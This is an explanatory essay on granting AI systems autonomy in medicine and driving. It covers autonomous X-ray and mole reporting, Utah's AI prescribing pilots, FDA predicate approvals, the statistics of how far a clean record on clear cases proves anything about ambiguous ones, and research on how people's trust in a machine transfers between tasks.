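A report on a chest X-ray may cover dozens of conditions, so software that wrote every report would have a far broader task than IDx-DR. The Lithuanian company Oxipit narrowed the task for its product ChestLink, which writes a report by itself only if it classifies the X-ray as normal with high confidence, and leaves every other X-ray to a radiologist. In 2022 ChestLink received a CE mark, which a company needs to sell a device in the European Union. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first such approval for autonomous reporting.

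Plesner and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, ran ChestLink on past X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals. Specialists in chest imaging judged 429 normal and 1,100 abnormal. ChestLink would have reported 130 by itself, of which 120 were normal and 10 were abnormal. Those 120 reports would have correctly removed 28 percent of the normal X-rays from the radiologists' work, or 7.8 percent of all the X-rays.

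About one in 13 of the X-rays that ChestLink would have labelled normal were abnormal, which seems high for a system that handles only the clearest cases. But only one of these ten X-rays had a finding that the researchers considered critical. The hospitals' own radiologists identified 72 percent of the abnormal X-rays in their reports, compared with ChestLink's 99 percent, although some of their omissions were probably minor changes that they saw no need to mention.

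The saving was small partly because the X-rays came from hospital patients, and nearly three-quarters were abnormal. A larger share of X-rays from family doctors' patients would be normal, so the software could remove more of them. A company can also set its software to remove more X-rays if it accepts more missed abnormalities. Plesner's team showed this in 2024 with another company's software and 1,961 X-rays.

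| Sensitivity the researchers set | Unremarkable X-rays removed, of 730 | Other X-rays wrongly removed, of 1,231 |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 | About 1 |
| 99.0% | 344 | About 12 |
| 98.0% | 385 | About 25 |

Moving from the first setting to the second nearly doubles the number of X-rays removed and adds about 11 misses. Moving to the third adds roughly as many misses again but removes only 41 more X-rays, so a hospital would need a good reason to use it.

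The 2024 study also found that the software's misses were more often critical than the radiologists'. When the software was set to miss the same share of X-rays as the radiologists' reports, 27 of its misses were critical, compared with 14 of theirs. A regulator who compared only the overall miss rates would have considered them equally safe.

Whether an X-ray is "normal" depends partly on how normal is defined. A healthy 25-year-old's X-ray shows no sign of disease, but an 80-year-old with lung disease may have old scars that haven't changed in years. Nash and colleagues found no agreed standard. Plesner's 2023 study counted any chronic change as abnormal, while the 2024 study counted some harmless ones as normal. The looser definition gives the software more X-rays to report, but it also requires a judgment about which scars matter, so the decision depends partly on an ambiguous rule as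 well as on what the X-ray shows.

Even a correct reading of an X-ray may not show what the patient needs. Nash and colleagues point out that a lifelong smoker with a cough and unexplained weight loss might need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. A radiologist who has read the referral can recommend the scan, but software given only the image can't, however clear the image is.

For now, UK hospitals can't use ChestLink in this way, because British rules on medical radiation require a human to sign off each report. Nash and colleagues want regulators to set out what evidence could justify changing those rules. They also want radiologists to reread a random sample of the X-rays that the software has called normal, because otherwise nobody would notice its misses and because reading normal X-rays keeps radiologists in practice. The public may need more persuading than the regulators, since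 in a survey the researchers cite, 80 percent of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5 percent endorsed autonomous AI.

### Moles

British hospitals let AI clear some patients with suspected skin cancer. A family doctor refers the patient, and a member of staff photographs the mole through a magnifying lens. DERM, an AI system made by the British company Skin Analytics, then classifies the mole. In some hospitals, a patient whose mole DERM classifies as harmless can go home without a dermatologist seeing the picture.

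DERM received a European CE mark for autonomous use in 2025, in the class for the highest-risk devices. The same year, NICE, the body that advises England's health service on treatments, conditionally recommended it for three years while hospitals collect more evidence. NICE's assessment suggested that DERM could roughly halve the number of these patients whom dermatologists have to assess. But there was little evidence on people with black or brown skin. On their skin, a mole that a dermatologist finds easy to judge may be unlike the cases the software learned from.

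More than 99 percent of the moles DERM clears turn out not to be melanoma, as its supporters often point out, but that figure is high partly because most moles that doctors refer are harmless. If 1,000 referred moles include 20 melanomas, and the software clears 500 harmless moles and one melanoma, 99.8 percent of its clearances are correct. Someone who cleared all 1,000 without looking would be right 98 percent of the time. A better measure is the share of melanomas the software misses, here one in 20, compared with the share dermatologists miss when looking at the same moles.

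American regulators have been more cautious about skin cancer. In January 2024, the FDA authorized DermaSensor, a handheld device that shines light on a suspicious mole and recommends either further investigation or monitoring. It is meant to help doctors who aren't dermatologists decide whether to refer a patient, and they may not rely on it alone. DermaSensor has no autonomy, although it addresses the same disease as DERM and a similar question. Moles are equally ambiguous in America and Europe, so ambiguity can't explain the difference. The setting may explain part of it, because DERM's patients have already reached a skin cancer service when the software assesses them.

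### Sepsis, where doctors dispute the diagnosis

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to an infection and can kill within hours. No single test identifies it. An older definition relied on signs of inflammation such as fever and a fast heartbeat, while the one specialists adopted in 2016 requires evidence that organs are failing. US hospitals must also use a separate federal definition when they report their quality of care. When Rhee and colleagues asked 94 intensive care doctors in 2016 to classify the same five written cases, their agreement had a kappa of only 0.29, close to the figure for major depression in the DSM-5 trials.

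Software has for years monitored hospital records for signs of sepsis. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used alert from Epic, a large supplier of medical record systems, on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. It raised an alarm in 18 percent of the stays but missed 67 percent of the patients who had sepsis. Epic has since revised the alert, so these figures shouldn't be used to judge current products. Part of the poor result may also come from differing definitions of sepsis, because Epic had developed the model using billing codes and Wong's team judged it by clinical criteria. How well an alert appears to perform can therefore depend on which definition a hospital chooses.

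In April 2024, the FDA authorized Sepsis ImmunoScore, an AI tool that combines 22 measurements into a risk score. The score is intended to inform clinicians, who must also consider other findings, and a sepsis alert by itself only interrupts someone's work.

That fits the idea of leaving ambiguous decisions to people, but it isn't obviously the best arrangement. Delay is dangerous in sepsis, as it is for a ship under missile attack, and an extra dose of antibiotics usually does less harm than untreated sepsis. A hospital could let software order the blood tests, or even the first dose, whenever the risk passed a set level. But with an alarm in 18 percent of stays, a great many patients would get antibiotics they didn't need, which cause side effects and breed resistant bacteria. A much more accurate alert would weaken that objection, even if doctors still disagreed about what counts as sepsis.

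### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah has gone further than the FDA by letting AI decide on treatment. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend a state rule for one company, initially for up to a year, while the company tests a product and reports the results. The first medical use it approved was prescription renewal by a chatbot from the company Doctronic.

To renew a prescription, a patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the bottle. The software checks a prescription database, asks about side effects, other medicines and recent tests, and then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the patient to a doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) covered 192 drugs, from allergy pills to antidepressants and blood thinners. It excluded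 controlled substances, new prescriptions and changes of dose. Doctors would review renewals for the first 250 patients before they reached the pharmacy, renewals for the next 1,000 patients afterward, and then a sample of 5 to 10 percent every month.

Doctronic argued that renewals are routine and that doctors often grant them without any contact with the patient. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which learned of the program only after it had started, disagreed. Its members wrote in April that "each refill requires reassessment," because a patient may have developed side effects or may no longer need the drug. They urged the state to suspend the program.

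Both could be right about what happens in practice. A doctor who renews 99 prescriptions out of 100 checks each one to find the patient whose prescription should change. Someone whose kidneys have got worse, for example, may need less of a blood thinner but feel exactly the same as last year, so asking the patient may not reveal the problem. A decision that nearly always has the same answer therefore isn't necessarily clear in each case.

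State officials refused to suspend the program, replying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still approving every renewal. The software therefore had no autonomy yet, although the agreement laid out how it would get some.

The state later changed those terms so that results with one group of medicines no longer count towards another. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Doctronic could at first move to the second phase after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medicines has to reach 250 separately. Under the old rule, a few hundred renewals of allergy pills and cholesterol drugs could have earned the software permission to renew blood thinners by itself. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

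Early results looked good. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reported that doctors agreed with the software about as often as they agreed with each other, and that the software tended to be too cautious. Agreement among doctors is a sensible benchmark, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* asks companies to publish the comparison. But it can make software look better than it is in areas where doctors often disagree, as pathologists do about atypia.

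### New prescriptions for acne

On October 5, 2026, Utah began a pilot that lets AI start a treatment. Nolla Health's app asks adults about their health, analyzes photographs of their face and prescribes creams or gels for mild to moderate acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of physician review:

- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it.
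- Up to the 500th patient, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterward.
- After that, a physician reviews a weekly sample.

Other accounts differ a little. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* says the second stage covers about 500 more patients. The state's FAQ describes weekly reviews in the second stage and monthly reviews of at least 10 percent of prescriptions in the third. Under its conditions for moving on, two physicians must check each prescription in the first stage and agree with the AI at least 95 percent of the time, and the AI must never have missed a "hard stop," a rule that forces it to refuse or refer a patient.

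The hard stops exclude anyone who is under 18, has severe acne, or is pregnant or breastfeeding. The AI can't order any pills, including isotretinoin, a strong acne drug that causes birth defects. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), it can only choose among treatments that people have approved in advance, and Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its recommendations in real cases.

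These limits reduce the harm of a mistake much more than they reduce the ambiguity. Rosacea and some infections can look like acne, and the AI has to distinguish them using photographs that patients take at home. A hard stop for pregnancy is a clear rule, but it works only if the patient knows she is pregnant and reports it. The pilot is reasonable because the wrong cream will usually do no worse than irritate someone's skin for a few weeks. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, told KSL that the company started with acne because creams treat it quite well.

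Utah's officials also seem to care more about harm than ambiguity. They say they chose renewals first because the task was narrow and "the safety question is easy to state plainly." But as a general rule, they are less willing to test a use if a wrong answer would do more harm or be "harder" to undo.

The pilot also shows that a physician's signature on a prescription doesn't mean a physician made the decision. Every prescription goes out under a licensed physician's name, even in the later stages, when no physician has seen it. The name is still worth having because it gives the patient someone to sue.

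### Did the renewals pilot open the way for the acne pilot?

Doctronic planned from the start to go beyond renewals. Its proposal called them "an ideal starting point" and described AI that could eventually handle "a significant share of routine care." Critics feared this expansion. Robert Steinbrook of the consumer group Public Citizen called the program "a dangerous first step toward more autonomous medical practice" (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026). *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), which is much more favorable to the program, called it "a measured step."

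The timing fits the critics' fear, since the acne pilot began about nine months after the renewals pilot went live. The application form in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products* lists the "operation of similar products" as evidence companies can offer that theirs will work. The slides that showed the medical board Doctronic's early results also included a request for help evaluating about 40 new proposals.

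But no public document seems to cite Doctronic's record as a reason to approve Nolla. The case for Nolla was based on its own tests, which Fadul said covered more than 10,000 cases. The state treats the two kinds of pilot as different, and acknowledges in its FAQ that starting a treatment carries more responsibility than renewing one. Doctronic's results also didn't gain Nolla any autonomy, because the state put Nolla back at the first stage, where a physician approves every prescription.

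The renewals pilot probably helped the acne pilot indirectly. By October, the office had stages it could reuse and a working group with the medical board, set up after the board complained. KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA had signaled it didn't plan to intervene over renewals, and that would have encouraged a company planning something more ambitious. This kind of change in what people consider normal doesn't require anyone to misuse evidence about renewals. Some of the change was for the better, since the medical board helped plan the acne pilot after having no say in the renewals pilot.

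The FDA has said nothing about renewals, but that doesn't establish whether Nolla's acne system is legal. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed the FDA's permission before it started.

Planned expansions may test the state's separation of one product from another. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic plans to add medicines once it has shown this is safe. Fadul would like Nolla to treat patients from the age of 13, and sees promise in treating urinary infections and influenza. KSL also reports that the company is exploring birth control, but success with acne cream would show very little about whether the same app can identify women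 at higher risk of blood clots on the pill.

### Approval by resemblance

Under section 510(k) of the federal law on medical devices, the FDA can clear a new device that is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use. Its technology may differ if the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and the company shows that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. If a device has no predicate and its risk is low or moderate, the company can use the De Novo route instead. A device authorized this way can serve as a predicate for later ones.

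Most AI medical devices enter the US market through the FDA's 510(k) pathway, which requires a device to be substantially equivalent to an earlier one, called a predicate. Of the 1,247 devices on the FDA's AI list at the time, 96 percent had come through this pathway, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. In 2023, Muehlematter and colleagues traced the predicates of AI devices and found that more than a third had an immediate predicate that didn't use AI.

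Each new device only has to resemble the one before it, so small differences can add up. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced the predicates of a metal hip implant that its maker recalled in 2010 because it failed too often. They went back more than five decades and included designs quite unlike the implant. If this happened with autonomous AI, approval to answer a narrow, clear question could gradually become approval to answer a broad, ambiguous one without anyone deciding that it should.

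The decisions that eye-screening software may make alone have hardly widened so far. The FDA authorized IDx-DR through its De Novo pathway in 2018 and cleared EyeArt through 510(k) in 2020. EyeArt's intended use was slightly wider, because it also reports whether the retinopathy threatens the patient's sight. Later systems have mostly changed the equipment. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes IDx-DR's successor, which works with a cheaper handheld camera and takes one picture of each eye instead of two, so it sees less of the retina. Because that could make more cases perceptually ambiguous, the company ran a new study at eight primary care sites, with FDA advice on the design, rather than relying only on the system's similarity to IDx-DR. AEYE-DS answers the same question as IDx-DR, which is whether a patient has more than mild diabetic retinopathy.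 *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports on three studies of how well it does so, with more than 1,200 patients. Eight years after IDx-DR was authorized, the best-known autonomous devices on the FDA's list still look for a single disease.

Advisory software has spread much further. In 2018, the FDA authorized a Viz.ai program that checks brain scans for a type of stroke and alerts a specialist. Other companies then got clearance in the same category for software that checks scans for bleeding in the brain, blood clots in the lungs and broken necks. The FDA could treat these as the same intended use because each program moves urgent scans up the queue, whatever the disease. This grouping is easier to defend when a radiologist will read every scan anyway.

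Which later products can rely on an approval therefore depends on how broadly the FDA describes the intended use. An advisory program probably couldn't serve as the predicate for one that acts alone, because removing the doctor changes the intended use. Whether software for one eye disease could be the predicate for software for another is less certain. The category the FDA created for IDx-DR covers software that screens for "retinal diseases or conditions" and doesn't mention diabetes, so a company with software for another retinal disease could try to use IDx-DR as its predicate. The FDA would require clinical tests of the new software and would also have to decide whether finding a different disease is the same intended use.

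## How much does a good record on clear cases prove about ambiguous ones?

Suppose a hospital's AI has read 10,000 clear X-rays by itself without an error, and the hospital now wants to let it read ambiguous ones too. How much its record proves about the ambiguous X-rays is a statistical question.

A perfect record doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. An AI that got one X-ray in 20,000 wrong would still have about a 61 percent chance of reading 10,000 without a mistake. Statisticians therefore work out how high the error rate could be before such a clean run became implausible. If the error rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance at 5 percent gives

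(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* is about 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who read that an operation has a complication rate of zero, or who haven't yet had a disaster with it themselves. The rule works well when *n* is above 30.

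For the hospital, 3/10,000 gives an upper bound of 0.03 percent on the error rate, with 95 percent confidence. This bound applies to future X-rays only if they contain the same mix of cases. If only 50 of the 10,000 were ambiguous, the bound for ambiguous X-rays is 3/50, or 6 percent. The two bounds are consistent, because an AI that got 6 percent of the ambiguous X-rays wrong would add only 0.03 percentage points to the overall error rate. If only five were ambiguous, an exact calculation gives a bound of 45 percent.

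To bring the upper bound on the error rate for ambiguous cases down to 1 percent, the system would have to read 300 of them without an error. About 50 in every 10,000 X-rays are ambiguous, so the hospital would have to wait for 60,000 X-rays.

But the AI may not need to be that good. If radiologists get 25 percent of the ambiguous X-rays wrong, then 11 correct answers in a row are enough to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the AI does better. If the AI's true error rate is 20 percent, it will make some mistakes, and the hospital would need about 440 ambiguous X-rays to have an 80 percent chance of showing that it does better. That number is manageable, so testing AI on ambiguous cases can be practical as long as someone can later find out the right answers, for instance from biopsies.

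The rule of three also assumes that the cases are independent, so 10,000 X-rays of the same 500 patients count as far fewer than 10,000 cases. And it assumes that someone would have noticed any errors, but the Army often couldn't tell when Patriot had made one in 1991.

Some statisticians consider the rule too pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative," and that people should use whatever else they know. The criticism is fair, because a bound of 6 percent doesn't mean the AI probably gets 6 percent wrong. But it is debatable whether the AI's record on 9,950 clear X-rays is useful evidence about the ambiguous ones.

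### The same system with a different mix of cases

Most records contain some errors, which people usually summarize as a single average error rate. Suppose an AI gets 0.1 percent of clear cases wrong and 10 percent of ambiguous ones. The table shows the results over 10,000 cases for two different mixes of clear and ambiguous cases.

| Clear cases | Ambiguous cases | Errors on clear cases | Errors on ambiguous cases | Overall error rate |
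|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,900 | 100 | About 10 | 10 | 0.2% |
| 8,000 | 2,000 | 8 | 200 | 2.1% |

The system is the same in both rows, but its overall error rate is ten times higher in the second. A reader who saw only the first row's 0.2 percent could not tell that half the errors came from 1 percent of the cases.

A change in the mix of cases can also hide an improvement. If engineers halved the error rate on ambiguous cases while the hospital moved from the first mix to the second, the overall rate would still rise to 1.1 percent, and the better software would look five times worse. A company could also lower its average error rate just by taking on more easy cases.

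### When does a record carry over?

A hospital might reasonably expect an AI that did unusually well on clear X-rays to do fairly well on ambiguous ones too. How far it should raise its expectations depends on how closely the two abilities go together among systems of this kind. In the simplest model, both abilities follow a bell curve, and the hospital measures each in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread, from what it had expected. Then

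change in estimate for ambiguous cases = correlation × surprise on clear cases

Suppose a hospital expects an AI to make errors on 20 percent of ambiguous X-rays, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the AI then does two standard deviations better than expected on clear ones. If the correlation between performance on the two kinds is 0.2, the estimate for ambiguous X-rays improves by 0.4 standard deviations, to 18 percent, and its standard deviation falls to 4.9 points. With a correlation of 0.8, the estimate improves by 1.6 standard deviations, to 12 percent, and its standard deviation falls to 3 points. So when the correlation is low, the hospital learns little about ambiguous cases even from an excellent record on clear ones.

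It is hard for a system to stand out on clear cases, because most systems get nearly all of them right. Suppose 95 percent of systems that are good at ambiguous cases would pass a test on clear ones, and 90 percent of systems that are bad at ambiguous cases would also pass. If a system had a 50 percent chance of being good at ambiguous cases before the test, a pass would raise that chance to only 51 percent.

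The correlation should be higher when the same things cause success on both kinds of case. A sharper camera helps a car see both a stop sign and a pedestrian half hidden by a truck. A company that investigates errors carefully on easy work will probably do the same on hard work. But a better camera doesn't help a drone decide whether a bridge is a military objective, so success that comes from good equipment is much weaker evidence about cases where the rule is ambiguous. The correlation can also be negative. A weapon with very broad criteria for what counts as a missile will rarely fail to recognize one, but it will mistake more jets for missiles, as Patriot did with the Tornado. A perfect record against missiles might therefore be a reason to worry more about mistakes with aircraft.

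Driverless cars offer some evidence that a good record carries over to harder or less familiar conditions. According to Waymo's figures, which run to June 2026, human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles on the Phoenix streets its cars use, and its cars have 0.56. In San Francisco, human drivers have 6.71 and its cars have 0.67. The San Francisco rate is therefore more than three times the Phoenix rate for human drivers, but only about 20 percent higher for Waymo's cars. Waymo also reports 86 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, a newer city for the company with different roads and traffic.

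An earlier comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, had less consistent results. It covers about 50 million driverless miles and crashes serious enough to report to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers overall, but 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco and 4 percent higher in Austin, where it had driven relatively little. The two comparisons may differ because they count different crashes. Either way, crash rates in a dangerous city don't isolate ambiguous cases, because most miles in San Francisco are routine too.

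Insurers have to estimate how far a company's driving record in some cities applies to a new one, because they must set a price before the company starts operating there. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, uses a standard actuarial method that blends each city's own record with the average for all cities. The more crashes a city has had, the more its own record counts. With 648 Waymo crashes in four metropolitan areas, the weight on a city's own record was between 0.12 and 0.46. Jang also tried letting cities with similar streets count more toward each other's estimates, since downtown Phoenix may have more in common with downtown Austin than with its own suburbs. Jang estimates that it would take data from about 12 cities to show that this improves the predictions.

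Software updates make it harder to rely on any of these records. Jang treats each release as a sudden change in risk, and Koopman (2025), posting in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* on a mailing list for safety engineers, writes that every update may invalidate previous experience. Waymo's trouble with stopped school buses, which began with an update, shows that this can happen. Another post in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* compares the problem to certifying an airliner, where the authorities know that most types of large airliner have proved safe but must decide whether a new type will be.

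### A thousand winter drives

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much a car's clean record in one setting should count as evidence of its safety in another. In the paper's example, a car has driven through a city in winter without a failure and will now drive there in summer. The aim is to show that it fails in no more than one summer scenario in 1,000. The assessor starts out 80 percent confident, for each season, that the car fails in no more than one scenario in 10,000. The assessor is also 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, because difficult conditions make up 9 percent of summer driving and 14 percent of winter driving.

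They then look for the least favorable set of beliefs that fits these assumptions, so that the answer is cautious. After 200 clean summer scenarios and none in winter, the assessor can be 84.4 percent confident. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises this to about 89.9 percent, as would adding about 120 summer ones. On average, then, each winter scenario is worth roughly an eighth of a summer one. Further winter driving adds less and less, up to a limit that depends on what the assessor believed at the start.

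An eighth is quite generous, but this example goes from a harder setting to an easier one, and staging by ambiguity does the reverse. A hospital that moves its AI from clear X-rays to ambiguous ones can't be 90 percent confident that the new cases are no harder, since it chose them for being harder. The method would have to start from a different assumption, perhaps that ambiguous cases are at most ten times as hard, and someone would have to justify that figure.

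Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also keep the car's software fixed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) covers major software updates as well as moves to another country. It treats the failure rates before and after the change as two separate unknowns, which an assessor can link but can't assume to be equal.

### Do people and machines find the same cases hard?

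When people sort cases into clear and ambiguous, they are usually judging how hard the cases are for humans. If different cases are hard for machines, a good record on the "clear" cases could cover some of the machine's hardest cases, or hardly any.

In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ranked the questions in six tests by how well thousands of language models had answered them. Most human measures of difficulty, such as the school grade a question was written for, had little or no relation to this ranking. Newer models did worse on the questions that were hard for older ones, so what is hard for one model seems to match what is hard for other models more closely than it matches what is hard for people.

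Kordi and colleagues also split the questions into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level and tested them on the others. Training helped most at neighboring levels and less as the gap grew. Sometimes it made a model worse at distant levels than with no extra training. This is only indirect evidence about what a good record proves, because the models were small and are now old, and because learning from easy questions is different from doing well on them.

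Studies give mixed results on whether AI makes more mistakes in cases where people disagree. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), on software that grades schoolchildren's short answers, found that disagreement among human graders did not reliably predict which questions language models graded badly. Models also struggled with some questions that people graded consistently. The paper attributes human disagreement to ambiguity and vague grading rules, and the models' failures partly to children's unusual spelling.

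*FriendBench* (2026) found more overlap between the conversations that were hard for people and those that were hard for models when both judged whether two speakers knew each other. The correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.56 for audio, 0.34 for video and 0.20 for transcripts. These figures rose to between 0.44 and 0.61 after the researchers allowed for the models' tendency to answer "stranger."

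Both results make sense if some cases are hard because information is missing and others because of how the machine processes the information it has. When two strangers chat like old friends, people and machines alike lack the information to tell that they are strangers, whereas a misspelled word is a problem mainly for the software. People's sense of what is ambiguous is probably a better guide to missing information than to processing problems.

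A small change can also make a clear case hard. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added an irrelevant detail to problems from a graduate economics exam. The detail hurt performance most on the problems that the models had rated easy. The models could identify the very hardest problems, but otherwise their ratings did not reliably predict whether they would succeed.

None of these four studies measured the correlation the hospital needs, between how well systems do on clear cases and how well they do on ambiguous ones. But the studies do give the hospital reason not to assume that the correlation is as high as 0.8.

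### What can 271 million miles settle?

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND, estimates how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove that they are safe. Americans then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a company would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its cars do no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars' death rate were 20 percent lower, the company would need more than 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of showing that they are safer. For injuries, which are far more common, it would need 161 million miles.

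In 2016 these distances seemed absurd, since Google's cars had driven only about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. That is enough to settle the question about injuries on the streets they use. The cars had about 180 injury crashes where human drivers would have had more than 1,000, a difference much too large to be chance.

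Waymo's record doesn't settle the question about deaths. The figure of 275 million miles applies only to a record with no deaths, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to detect a significant difference in fatal crashes, so it doesn't report them separately. Kalra and Paddock's benchmark also covers all American roads, while Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways and comes from cities with little or no snow.

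Waymo's cars had about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, against about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. The overall difference is clear, but narrower comparisons, such as those for a single city, are less reliable because they involve so few crashes. Waymo had no such crashes in Atlanta, which it reports as a 100 percent reduction. Human drivers would have had about two over the same distance, so a driver no safer than them would have had none about 15 percent of the time.

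How safe a driverless car looks also depends on the baseline, and companies and critics can each choose one that favors their case. The newsletter Changing Lanes discusses a report that put Waymo's rate of fatal and serious crashes at 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. A single incident made up a third of the report's statistical case. Koopman warns that companies have an incentive to pick a flattering baseline, for example by comparing driving in low-risk conditions with an average that includes high-risk ones.

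Waymo argues that its crash rate couldn't be so low if its cars were unable to handle many of the challenging situations that people face. This is a good argument for common situations, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, but a much weaker one for rare situations. Suppose Waymo's cars met a certain situation once every million miles, always handled it wrongly, and injured someone one time in ten. That would have caused about 27 extra injury crashes by now, and Waymo's advantage over human drivers would have fallen only from 82 percent to just under 80.

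### Records with the hard cases taken out

The miles in the 2016 report have another weakness, because trained test drivers sat behind the wheel, ready to take over if the car was about to fail. Google's cars had 11 crashes between 2009 and 2015. If the drivers prevented 12 others by taking over, the cars would have had more than twice as many crashes without them. Kalra and Paddock note that developers can analyze each takeover to estimate what the car would have done. This recovers some of the missing evidence, but the estimate depends on the developer's model of the car and of everyone around it.

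Waymo's driverless miles don't have this problem, since nobody is at the wheel. But remote workers still give the cars information in some challenging situations, so the record doesn't show how the cars would do without that help.

Selection can distort a hospital's record even more. Suppose a hospital has 8,000 clear X-rays and 2,000 ambiguous ones, and its AI misreads 0.1 percent of the clear ones and 10 percent of the ambiguous ones. An experienced radiographer first sends 1,900 of the ambiguous X-rays straight to a doctor. The AI reads the other 8,100 and makes 18 errors, a rate of 0.2 percent. Because of that figure, an administrator decides that the radiographer's check is a waste of money and lets the AI read everything. It now makes 208 errors, 190 of them on X-rays that the radiographer would have sent to a doctor.

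The administrator's mistake is easy to make because the record is accurate. An auditor who checked all 8,100 readings would find the same 18 errors. But the missing cases aren't in the AI's results, so only someone who knew about the radiographer would know to look for them.

Giving an AI autonomy first on unambiguous cases deliberately produces a record of mostly clear cases. The better an institution is at keeping ambiguous cases away from the AI in the first stage, the less the AI's record can show about how it handles them. If the sorting were perfect, even a record of a million X-rays read without an error would include no ambiguous ones.

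## Does success on clear cases make people trust AI on ambiguous ones?

An AI's good record on clear cases is weak evidence of how it will do on ambiguous ones, but radiologists who have watched an AI read clear X-rays correctly for years may come to trust it with every X-ray.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust is more trust than the machine's abilities justify, and distrust is less.

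A person's trust in AI can match its average accuracy but be wrong for one kind of case. In the imaginary hospital, AI gets 99.5 percent of the clear X-rays right and 80 percent of the ambiguous ones, or 95.6 percent overall. A radiologist who expects 95.6 percent accuracy on any X-ray overtrusts the AI by almost 16 percentage points on the ambiguous ones. Her trust lacks what Lee and See call "functional specificity," because she judges the system as a whole.

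Lee and See also separate trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behavior. A tired radiologist may accept an answer she doubts, and another may trust the software but reread every X-ray because her hospital requires it. The Patriot crews had a minute or less to decide, so their firing doesn't show how much they trusted the computer. People's descriptions of themselves can even be the opposite of how they behave. In an experiment Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency noticed 53.4 percent of an automated system's failures, while the others noticed only 18.7 percent. Experiments that record what people do are therefore more useful here than ones that only ask how they feel.

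### Reasons to think people hold back

*Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (Soh, Xie and colleagues, 2019) tested whether seeing a machine succeed at one job makes people trust it about equally with every other, as it would if they simply trusted or distrusted the machine as a whole. The 32 participants watched a real robot pick up objects and find its way around a mock apartment. In virtual reality, they also sat in a self-driving car as it parked and drove through junctions. Each person sorted the tasks into easy and hard ones and saw two demonstrations, which both succeeded or both failed. They then rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the machine with tasks they hadn't seen it do.

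After the household demonstrations, people's trust ratings for a similar task differed by an average of 0.28 points from their ratings for the task they had watched. For a different kind of task, the average difference was 1.78 points. One participant who had seen the robot pick up a bottle trusted it to pick up a can of chips because the shapes were alike.

Trust also seemed to transfer more easily from hard tasks to easy ones than from easy to hard. Among people who saw the car succeed, the gap in trust between the task they had watched and an easier one was 1.25 points, compared with 2.43 for a harder one. The household experiment reportedly gave the same result, though its two averages seem to be swapped in the paper. This is good news for anyone who wants to start with clear cases, because it suggests that people who see a machine do an easy task remain wary of letting it do a hard one.

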